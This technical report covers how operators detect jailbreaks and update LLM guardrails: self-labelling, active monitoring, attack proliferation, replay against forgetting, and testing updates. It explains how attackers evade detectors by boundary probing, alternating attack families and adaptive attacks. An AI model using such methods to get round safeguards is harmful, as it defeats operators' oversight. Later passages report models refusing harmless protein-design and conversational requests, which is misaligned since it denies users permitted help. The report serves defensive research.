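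A detector trained on the first month's data and then left alone got steadily worse. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The self-labelling version worked as follows:

1. Train the detector on one month of prompts labelled by people.
2. Use it for a week to label every new prompt as harmful or benign.
3. Add those prompts and labels to all the earlier training data.
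4. Retrain on the whole collection, and use the new detector for the following week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly self-labelling reduced the false negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining each week on correct labels for every prompt did no better. The result depended on how much human-labelled data the detector started with, as these false negative rates show:

| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | No retraining | Self-labels | Correct labels |
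|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |

A simplified example shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose a detector blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and each month's new jailbreaks would score 0.2 lower than the last month's if the detector were not updated. If the scores start at 0.9, they fall to 0.7, 0.5 and then 0.3, so a fixed detector misses the jailbreaks from the third month on. A self-labelling detector correctly labels the jailbreaks that score 0.7 as harmful and trains on them, so the next month's variants also score about 0.7. But if the attackers jump straight to a jailbreak that scores 0.3, the detector labels it benign, and retraining on that label makes it score similar jailbreaks even lower.

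Self-labelling also reverses the usual finding in active learning that the examples nearest the boundary are the most useful. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 99.8% when it trained on all the prompts and 98.0% with no retraining. A classifier is also most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about.

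The data probably made self-labelling look easier than it would be in practice. The website supplied only 76 templates for about 3,000 jailbreaks, so in most weeks many of the jailbreaks would have been familiar templates with new questions attached.

### Trying a suspected jailbreak on other questions

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It relies on the fact that a reusable jailbreak should also work with other harmful questions. The method needs no training and handles each prompt in four steps:

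1. A moderation tool checks the protected model's answer. The process continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the question from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak.
3. The system inserts ten known harmful questions into that text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.
4. It counts the kinds of harm in the ten answers. If it finds at least five, it classifies the text as a jailbreak.

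Counting kinds of harm instead of harmful answers rules out a common false alarm. Sometimes the test model ignores the inserted question and keeps answering the original one. It may then give ten harmful answers, but all of the same kind, so the count is one.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-labelling detector did better on this data, but much worse on two automated attacks absent from it. When those attacks drew harmful answers, the self-labelling detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, while active monitoring caught 51% and 79%.

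Piet and colleagues nevertheless recommend active monitoring for alerting human analysts and doubt that it suits automatic retraining. On a service with a million benign requests a day, a 1% false positive rate could add 10,000 wrong labels to the training data every day. Some false alarms came from the moderation tool, which reacted to words such as "abuse" in a request to summarise research on child protection. Others came from plainly harmful questions that the test model answered without any jailbreak. An analyst can discard both kinds and add only confirmed jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

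### Attackers who adapt

The two automated attacks were new methods that appeared abruptly, so a self-labelling detector would have marked most of their probes as benign and learned to allow them.

Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either did not know about the detector or did not try to get around it. Boundary probing violates this assumption. Someone who probes a detector keeps changing a harmful request until the detector wrongly labels it benign. With self-labelling, each successful evasion would then enter the training data as a benign example, even if the attacker did not intend to poison it. Self-labelling may therefore be useful for following widely shared jailbreaks and gradual changes in ordinary traffic, but operators shouldn't use it to label probes.

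### Attacks that nobody flags

Human reviewers avoid this problem only for the requests they see. Most operators send reviewers what a detector has flagged, so an attack that no detector notices never receives a label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. In the standard example, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses, a judge decides whether to release defendants before trial. The court learns whether the released defendants reoffend, but not whether the detained defendants would have.

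Fraud detection has the same problem, but only with the payments it blocks. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) explains that a bank never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, but eventually learns whether the payments it allowed were. A guardrail's operator can't count on learning the truth about the requests it allowed, because a person who obtains forbidden instructions has no reason to complain.

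In Sangfor's tests, a competing guardrail called AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when it receives inputs that look unusual, never reacted to two new categories of misinformation because the requests read like ordinary text. Sangfor learns about such gaps mainly from its customers. It also searches its traffic for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, and its staff decide whether each group represents a new kind of harm. This search could miss a harmful request on a subject that the training data already covers well.

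The most general remedy is for people to review a random sample of allowed traffic, including requests that raised no suspicion. This is easier for a guardrail than for a court, because the operator has the text of the request and can label it afterwards. But harmful requests are rare, so the sample has to be large. If reviewers read 3,000 allowed requests and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 0.1%. A million allowed requests could still include about 1,000 missed attacks.

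Operators can use reviewers' time better by sampling suspicious requests more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 10,000 of the million allowed requests scored close to the threshold. Reviewers read one in ten of these and find 20 harmful requests, which implies about 200 in that group. They read one in 300 of the other 990,000 and find one harmful request, which implies about 300 more. The estimated total is 500, but it could easily be wrong because more than half of it comes from a single request. If the operator had reviewed only the requests near the threshold, the estimate would have been 200, with no sign that it left out harmful requests elsewhere.

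### Privacy and consent

Reviewing and training on traffic means using conversations that people may have thought were private. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic asked users of its consumer products whether it could use their chats to improve its models and safeguards. It keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses. It doesn't use deleted conversations for future training, and the change doesn't cover business customers or developers who use Claude through its API.

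Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) reports that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had opted in, whereas the new terms allow it unless they opt out. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* reproduces a clause under which Anthropic will still train on material flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Without such an exception, attackers could keep their probes out of the training data by changing a setting. But the exception also covers everyone whom a detector flags by mistake.

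Operators can reduce the intrusion by keeping less data. Uber's routine monitoring records decisions and totals but not the text of conversations. When Uber does keep text to improve the guardrail, it takes only a sample, removes or reduces sensitive content, restricts access and deletes the text after a fixed period. But removing details can make labelling harder. For example, a request to find a particular woman's home address may look harmless once the names are gone.

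Consent also affects the random sample. If an operator may train on unflagged conversations only when users have agreed, an attacker who opts out and avoids detection will never appear in the training data. A short retention period adds to the problem, because an operator who recognises a new attack after two months cannot search deleted conversations for earlier examples.

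## Updating the defence from labelled probes

When labels show that a defence has allowed a harmful request, the operator can write a rule, move the blocking threshold, retrain the guardrail or retrain the main language model. These updates differ in how soon they take effect, how many related attacks they stop and how much else they change.

### Choosing what to change

| Update | Rough time needed | What it stops | Main side effect |
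|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Minutes to hours | Requests that match the rule | Blocks harmless requests that also match |
| Lower threshold | Seconds | Harmful requests that scored just below the old threshold | Blocks harmless requests with similar scores |
| Retrained guardrail | Hours to days | The attack and many of its variants | May forget earlier attacks |
| Retrained main model | Days to weeks | The attack wherever people use the model, with or without a guardrail | May change the model's ordinary answers |

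Rules suit operators who see too few failures to retrain on. *LiSA* uses rules because its operators learn of failures only from occasional user reports. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that consults written knowledge bases, which an automated process updates every week or month with summaries of new jailbreak methods. The process uses popularity as a rough guide to which data sets to include, so it may overlook attacks too new to be popular.

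Moving the threshold teaches the defence nothing, so it makes sense mainly as an emergency measure while the operator prepares something better.

Retraining the guardrail can teach it what many attacks have in common without changing the main model's answers. Retraining the main model is riskier because the same weights produce all its answers. OpenAI accepts this risk for the agent in its Atlas browser, which it retrains against newly found attacks. *MAGIC* (2026) describes training a main model against an attacker that also learns, using equal numbers of harmful and benign requests so that the model doesn't become less useful.

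An operator can also combine these updates by adding a rule on the first day, retraining a guardrail on the second and changing the main model in its next scheduled release.

### One example and a thousand variants

Operators had long tried to build a defence that would resist every jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed blocking each new kind of jailbreak soon after it first succeeds. The difficulty is that the operator may have only one example of it. Their answer was attack proliferation, which means generating many variants of one observed attack to use as training data:

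1. A language model reads the observed jailbreak and summarises its strategy.
2. It writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else harmful.
3. It repeats this for many harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy.
4. The operator updates the defence with the original jailbreak, the variants and a set of harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues tried this on six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each protected by the guardrail Llama Guard 2. They compared five ways of updating:

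- A language model writes text patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts.
- The operator retrains the guardrail on the attacks and harmless prompts.
- The operator trains a simple separate classifier on embeddings of the same prompts.
- The guardrail receives the five most similar known attacks as examples each time it judges a request.
- The system adds a reminder of the safety rules to the user's prompt before the main model reads it.

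Retraining the guardrail worked best. After the operator had seen one example of each strategy, retraining reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result, by 99.6% on new attacks using those strategies. The reduction was 93.6% on variants the operator had not seen, such as the same disguise with a different encoding. If half of all attempts had succeeded before the update, about 0.2% would still succeed with the same strategies and 3.2% with the variants.

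Text patterns also did well against the same strategies, with more than a fifteenfold reduction from one example each. But they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants. This is the usual weakness of rules, because an attacker who knows that a pattern has blocked one wording can try another.

The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Without variants, the retrained guardrail let through 12% of attacks, averaged over both tests. With 1,000 attempts per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size throughout by repeating examples when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate by only about 40%, and results for the models in between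 did not improve steadily with size.

Some of the variants were faulty. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. The training set contained about 1,000 examples per strategy, the same as the number of attempts, so Peng and colleagues apparently kept such failures and labelled them harmful. The guardrail still performed well, but an operator who doesn't check that variants are harmful before labelling them so is training it to block some harmless requests.

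### What rapid response assumes

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though the retrained guardrail did so only slightly. Peng and colleagues had reset its threshold after training to hold the refusal rate at its previous level, so the better results came from better scores rather than a stricter threshold. They measured refusals on real ChatGPT conversations from which moderation tools had already removed inappropriate content, so few would have been close to the decision boundary. The guardrail had also trained on harmless prompts from the same collection, which they acknowledge probably helped.

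They also assumed that the operator can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has it, perhaps because the check takes too long to run while the model is producing the answer. In the experiments, a language model judged which answers were harmful, and they treated its verdicts as correct. An operator whose judge makes mistakes would miss some attacks and generate a thousand variants of some false alarms.

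The delay also limits which harms this approach can prevent. If an attacker obtains 20 harmful answers an hour, and the operator needs 6 hours to notice the attack and 16 to retrain the guardrail, the attacker will have 440 answers by then. A rule released an hour after detection would reduce the total to 140, if it worked. Either figure may be tolerable for insults or spam, but not if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response most useful where each failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers.

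### Learning from unfamiliar inputs

Rapid response needs an attack that is known to have succeeded. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that requirement by updating a guardrail whenever it receives an unfamiliar input. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model.

The guardrail is a small language model with 137 million parameters, trained on plainly worded safe and unsafe prompts. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures how far that list lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one. If the prompt is further from both than 99% of the training prompts were, the guardrail flags it as unfamiliar. The system then trains on the flagged prompt without human review. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original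 weights unchanged.

Yang and colleagues simulated ten kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they gave the guardrail about 50 examples, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The guardrail reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates and a maximum of 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

Yang and colleagues used the F1 score to check whether the guardrail still handled plainly worded prompts. The score is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is precision and *r* is the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail catches. The median score was 85% after LoRA updates and 80% after updates that changed every weight, so they concluded that LoRA causes less forgetting.

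Neither score is very reassuring. Of the 954 prompts in this test, 640 were harmful. If harmful prompts are the positive class, a guardrail that blocked all 954 would have 67% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 80%. The fully retrained version may therefore have learned to block nearly everything, which would not be surprising because the updates contained only attacks.

The trigger would also be much less precise on a service where jailbreaks are rare. In a test with slightly more jailbreaks than plain prompts, 96.8% of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks, which implies about 33 false alarms among 954 plain prompts, or 3.5%. If one request in a thousand were a jailbreak, the same false-alarm rate would mean that about 97% of flagged prompts were not jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues updated the guardrail using only correctly flagged jailbreaks, so they did not measure the effect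 of training it on the false alarms as well.

In another test, they updated a single guardrail on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test example of each. But they tested it on each attack just after training it on that attack, so it might have forgotten the first by the time it learned the tenth.

### Six rounds of updates at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes Sangfor's production guardrail. Staff start every round by confirming either a new jailbreak technique, which disguises a familiar harm, or a new category of harm, which may appear in ordinary language. Three agents (programs that use language models to carry out a task) then run the rest of the round. People step in again only if the process fails twice.

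The generation agent writes about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new jailbreak technique, it derives rewriting rules from the confirmed examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. The pool covers ten categories of harm, so the examples use the technique for many purposes. The agent rewrites benign requests in the same style so that the style alone doesn't count as evidence of harm. Between 20% and 30% of the benign examples must be close to the boundary.

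For a new category of harm, all the benign examples must be close to the boundary. In one category, dangerous safety advice, a harmful example tells people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its benign counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave. If the benign examples had been about unrelated subjects, the guardrail could have learned to block any mention of gas leaks.

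The validation agent checks the labels and then finds which examples are still hard for the current guardrail. The guardrail classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail is wrong even once or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. The agent keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones.

The gambling round shows why it keeps any easy ones. The original guardrail had allowed more than half of the requests for help with gambling, so most of the hard examples were harmful. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard benign ones. Training on those alone would push the guardrail too far towards blocking. The agent therefore added easy examples, in a higher proportion on the benign side. Sangfor compared this selection with three alternatives:

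| Training examples from the gambling round | Total | F1 score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 4,000 | 97.3% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 90.1% | 8.8% |
| Hard, plus 760 easy harmful and 140 easy benign | 2,980 | 94.0% | 8.0% |
| Hard, plus 380 easy harmful and 280 easy benign | 2,740 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

In the role-play round, keeping only the hard examples hurt performance similarly. Reversing the proportions of easy examples reduced performance by only about one point, so the evidence for choosing them so carefully comes mainly from the gambling round. Using all 4,000 examples also worked well in both rounds, so an operator with enough computing power could skip this selection.

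The routing agent trains the new version, then uses that version's scores to decide whether to release it, give it a second stage of training or ask for new data. Training takes about 6 of the 16 hours in a typical round, and generating and checking the examples takes another 8.

The table gives F1 scores for the six threats that Sangfor followed through six rounds.

| Threat | Original guardrail | After its own round | After the sixth round |
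|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| False claims about territory | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The last column is better evidence against forgetting than AdaptiveGuard's test, because it includes old threats that Sangfor retested after several later updates. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also stayed about the same or rose. The starting scores are probably somewhat too low, since Sangfor built the tests partly from mistakes its guardrail had made in live traffic. The final version scored between 92% and 97% on attacks reproduced from published research, but those tests contained no benign requests, so they could not reveal false positives.

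AdaptiveGuard missed two of these threats altogether. On the other four, Sangfor gave it the full set of generated examples, and its final scores were still lower. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with the doubts about AdaptiveGuard's trigger.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's process handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training data, which the generating models wrote poorly. Attack proliferation therefore leaves gaps in the defence wherever the generator is weaker than the attacker. The process also handles only single requests and single exchanges, not attacks spread over a conversation.

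### Forgetting as a game

A neural network that trains only on new data can lose skills it had before. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) traces the first report of this "catastrophic forgetting" to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Forgetting is especially dangerous for a defence because attackers can deliberately return to an old method.

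Suppose attackers have two families of attack, A and B, and the defence can cover only one at a time. If the operator always covers the last family seen, an attacker who alternates wins every round:

| Round | Defence covers | Attacker uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | Attack succeeds |
| 2 | B | A | Attack succeeds |
| 3 | A | B | Attack succeeds |
| 4 | B | A | Attack succeeds |

The operator does better by choosing at random. If the defence covers A with probability *q*, an attack from A succeeds with probability 1 − *q* and an attack from B with probability *q*. The attacker will choose the family with the higher probability of success, so the operator's best choice is *q* = 1/2, which lets half the attacks through. The operator must also choose again each round and keep the choice secret, because one probe would reveal which family the defence was covering.

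To do better than half, the defence needs enough capacity to cover both families, and training has to include both. Replay means mixing earlier training examples into an update. The table shows the attacker's success rate with and without it:

| | Training on the latest family only | Training with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Room for one family | Up to 100% | 50% at best for the operator |
| Room for both families | Up to 100% | 0% |

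A simple blocklist illustrates all four cases. If it has one slot, adding "loans" removes "pills", even if the operator has kept the old pill advertisements. If it has two slots but the operator rebuilds it each week from only that week's spam, "pills" still disappears whenever the pill advertisements stop for a week. If the operator rebuilds the two-slot list from both weeks' spam, it blocks both words. The spam filters of Dalvi and colleagues, which swung between two levels of performance, had the same problem as the two-slot list rebuilt from a single week's spam.

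Real models have no clearly marked slots, but capacity still matters. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training failed on their small image networks.

### Choosing which attacks to replay

Sangfor can replay all its retained data in every round because its guardrail is small. The six rounds added at most about 17,000 examples to the roughly 200,000 used to train the original version. Repeating all earlier safety training after every new attack would take far more computation for a large main model, so the operator has to choose a sample of the earlier data to replay.

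*Amnesia* (2026) notes that even a small store of old examples reduces forgetting, but warns that an attacker who controlled the choice of examples could bring the forgetting back. A purely random sample may contain almost nothing from a rare family. Drawing the same number of examples from each family avoids this.

The operator can also favour attacks that still work. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combines replay of old attacks with a main model that plays both attacker and defender. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises that system for ranking old attacks by a judge's score without considering the score's uncertainty. A model's answers to the same attack vary, so one chance refusal could remove a dangerous attack from training.

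Their alternative counts each stored attack's successes, *s*, and failures, *f*, against the model in training. It estimates the attack's chance of success as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). An attack with one success and one failure has the same 50% estimate as an attack with ten of each, but the first estimate is much less certain. For each training step, the system draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible success rates and replays the attacks with the highest values. It will sometimes draw a very high value for the less certain attack, and so test that attack again.

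Old evidence also becomes less reliable as the model changes, so by default Yu and colleagues reduce both counts by 10% each round, which leaves about 35% of the original evidence after ten rounds. This makes the estimate less certain, so an attack that the model once resisted may be tried again. They report that their full method, which also rewards the attacker for variety, improved resistance to unfamiliar attacks without making the model less capable.

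Their definition of forgetting is lenient, however, because it compares an old attack's current success rate with its rate when the attacker first found it. Suppose an attack worked 60% of the time at first, 5% after training and 50% some rounds later. The model has forgotten most of what it learned, but this definition would not count that as forgetting. An operator should compare the current rate with the lowest rate since the update that was meant to stop the attack.

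### When replay is not enough

Replay relies on one defence being able to resist both families. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that for some pairs of attacks, a classifier that resists one must be vulnerable to the other. In its experiments on images, models trained against several types of attack usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each type alone.

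The example constructed by Tsipras and colleagues helps explain why. A classifier that relies on its one strong feature resists small shifts, but fails if an attacker can change that feature completely. Relying on the many weak features instead protects against that attack but leaves the classifier vulnerable to small shifts. Neither storing examples of both attacks nor using a larger model resolves this conflict.

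*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured such conflicts among 21 attacks on image classifiers. Overall, the losses in resistance outweighed the gains. Training against small pixel changes improved resistance to most attacks that alter an image in more natural ways, but training against most of those attacks weakened resistance to small pixel changes. An operator who adds an attack to the training set may therefore weaken the defence against others.

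For text, the most obvious conflict is between an attack and a legitimate request with the same wording. A burglar and a locksmith's apprentice may ask the same question about a lock. More replay or capacity won't separate the two requests, because their text is identical. The operator has to use other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, or decide which error is worse.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studies the case where researchers publish a new attack after an operator has released a defence. The operator needs to update the defence quickly without losing resistance to earlier attacks. Retraining from scratch is the safer way to keep that resistance, but attackers can use the new attack until retraining finishes.

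### A recipe for one update

Suppose an operator has confirmed 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique and wants to retrain a guardrail. A reasonable training set might look like this:

| Part of the training set | Number | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed new attacks | 20 | They show what attackers actually send |
| Generated variants of these attacks | 1,000 | They keep the guardrail from memorising a few wordings |
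| Attacks from earlier updates | 1,000 | They prevent forgetting |
| Benign requests in the same style as the new attacks | 1,020 | They teach the guardrail to judge the purpose, not the style |
| Ordinary benign requests | 1,000 | They keep false positives low in normal traffic |

Half of the examples are benign, as in the training sets of Peng and colleagues. There are as many benign requests in the attack's style as new attacks and their variants combined, because Sangfor generates equal numbers of each. By Sangfor's rule, roughly 200 to 300 of these benign requests should also be close to the decision boundary. These numbers are a starting point and have not been tested to see whether they are optimal. For a new category of harm, the operator should replace the benign requests in the attack's style with harmless requests on the same subject, all close to the boundary.

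The operator then works through these steps:

1. Set aside the other 10 confirmed attacks before generating anything, so that no variant of them enters the training set.
2. Generate the variants from the remaining 20, using several harmful purposes and, if possible, more than one language model.
3. Remove variants that no longer ask for anything harmful. An unguarded test model can catch many of these, and a person should read a sample.
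4. Draw the old attacks evenly from every earlier family, then add extra examples of any that the current guardrail has started to miss.
5. Retrain from the base version if the guardrail is small enough. Otherwise, train a small set of added weights on the same mixture.
6. Reset the threshold to the false positive rate that the service can accept.

Peng and colleagues set their threshold on the same labelled examples used to train the guardrail. Recent benign traffic that was not used in training gives a more realistic estimate of the false positive rate.

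## Testing an update before and after release

An operator who has retrained a guardrail on a new attack still has to find out whether the new version is better than the old one. Six tests, run in this order, cover most of what can go wrong:

| What the operator tests the new version on | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| The attack that prompted the update | The retraining did not work |
| Variants of that attack held out of training | The guardrail memorised particular wordings |
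| Attacks from every earlier family | The update has reopened an old weakness |
| Benign inputs that resemble the attack | The guardrail learned the attack's style or subject instead of its purpose |
| Ordinary traffic | The update would block too many users |
| New attacks by someone who knows the new defence | The guardrail resists only attacks that people have already found |

An update can block the original attack and still be wrong. *DeepDiff* (2026) tested ways to find faulty software security patches, using a set of 630 patches, 496 of them wrong. Running the patched programs on benign inputs exposed 6% of the wrong patches, while comparing each patched program's behaviour with the original's on the same inputs exposed 64%. An operator can make the same comparison by running the old and new guardrails on identical inputs and having someone read the cases where they disagree.

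### Old and new attacks

Suppose the operator set aside 10 confirmed attacks before training, and the new guardrail blocks all 10. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a guardrail that missed a quarter of such attacks would still block all 10 about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Generated variants can make the test much larger, but they should come from a different language model than the training variants. Otherwise, the test may only measure how well the guardrail recognises one model's writing.

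The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, distinguishes the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the attack success rate, which also requires the main model to give a harmful answer. If 20% of attacks pass the guardrail and the main model refuses 90% of those, the attack success rate is 2%. An operator who tracked only the attack success rate could overlook a badly weakened guardrail until the main model changed and refused fewer attacks.

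Replay makes forgetting less likely, but the operator still has to check earlier attacks one by one, because the overall catch rate can rise even when some of those attacks start working again. Suppose the old version caught 900 of 1,000 stored attacks. If the new version catches 60 that the old one missed but misses 40 that the old one caught, its total rises to 920.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) found in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that up to 3–6% of previously detected malware got past a detector after an update. These errors, which they call negative flips, can occur even when average performance improves. Penalising changes to the old version's correct decisions during training reduced these errors by up to half.

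*P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing software, permanently records every confirmed way around a patch and rejects a new patch if any of them works again. That rule may be too strict for a guardrail with thousands of stored attacks, since almost any retraining will change a few decisions. A reasonable compromise is to reject an update if any attack that could do serious harm works again, but to allow a small number of the other attacks to do so.

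### Benign inputs and small increases

The benign inputs that resemble an attack have to be new too, because the guardrail has already trained on some. Public collections such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts for the same purpose, can help. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists both as tests of benign prompts near the safety boundary. But neither is likely to resemble an attack that appeared last week, so the operator will usually have to write some examples.

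These inputs are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on them will be much higher than ordinary users experience. The operator needs a random sample of recent benign traffic to estimate the ordinary rate. Suppose the new version blocks none of 3,000 such requests. If its true false positive rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That is just under 5% for *p* = 0.1%, and smaller for any higher rate. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In general, zero errors in *n* inputs gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*.

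A sample of 3,000 benign requests can rule out a disastrous update, but it can't reliably detect a small increase in refusals. An update that raises the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points produces, on average, only 1.5 extra refusals in the sample, and there is a 22% chance of seeing none. Each such update looks almost the same as the version before it, but 52 weekly updates add 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 points. A service with a million benign requests a day would then block 26,000 more of them every day.

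The operator can keep small weekly increases in refusals from adding up by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one, such as last January's, and limiting the total increase for the year. A limit of 0.1 percentage points a year allows only about 0.002 points a week, or 20 extra refusals per million requests. To measure an increase that small, the operator has to run both versions on a very large amount of traffic.

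Over-refusal can also rise suddenly. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 language models the same protein-design questions about harmless human proteins and about dangerous organisms and toxins. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, with no improvement in detecting the dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's high refusal rates come from the system through which users reach the models, not from the models' weights. If so, testing the model alone would have missed the problem.

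Operators can reverse over-refusal if they keep measuring it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) follows a conversational model through 15 production versions. On internal traffic, false refusals peaked at over 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and settled at around 20% by the fifteenth. On user traffic, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%, because the developers used those from each version to correct later versions.

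### Why fixed attack sets flatter a defence

A filter that blocks only exact copies of 1,000 known attacks would score 100% on those attacks but fail as soon as an attacker changed a word. Trained guardrails generalise better than this, but testing them on attacks they trained on can't show how much better.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, while the accuracy of one version of IBM's Granite Guardian fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but the new prompts may also have been harder, since about half of them presented harmful requests as business or research work.

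*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop, with a public detector's F1 score falling from 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data to 0.000 on unseen prompts. This comparison also has a weakness, because the unseen prompts were plainly worded requests, which a detector built to recognise disguised instructions might not flag even if it had memorised nothing.

The operator should hold out whole families of attacks for testing, or train on attacks up to a certain date and test on later ones. Splitting one collection at random isn't enough, because most of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues collected reused a small number of templates, and a random split would put most templates in both the training and test sets. Dated collections make it possible to split by date, though even the later attackers were not trying to beat this particular guardrail.

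### An attacker who knows the new defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most. To test an update this way, an operator needs to give testers full information about it and retrain any automated attacker against the new version.

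Almost any defence will eventually let something through, so this test should measure how much effort a successful attack takes. A success rate means little without the number of tries. Luo and Han sent plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, and counted a request as successful if any try produced a harmful answer. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries per request, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. Luo and Han therefore give similar attacks the same number of tries, and an operator comparing two versions of a guardrail should do the same.

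Even a very large test may find too few successes to compare two versions. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built and found one serious vulnerability, less than a third of the old system's rate. But if both systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

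### When the underlying model changes

A guardrail's error rates can change even when the guardrail itself does not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies guardrails that read a language model's internal activations. "Probe" in the title means a classifier of this kind, not the boundary probes that attackers send. Cunningham and colleagues use such a probe to screen all traffic before a larger classifier examines the suspicious part.

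If the operator replaces the language model, the same prompts produce different activations and therefore different scores. Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the operator has set the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of benign prompts.

| Effect of the new model on every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
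|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 75% |
| Raises it by 1 | 9% | 95% |
| Lowers it by 1 | 0.04% | 37% |

The classifier separates harmful from benign prompts equally well in all three rows. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so an operator who checks only this measure will not see the change.

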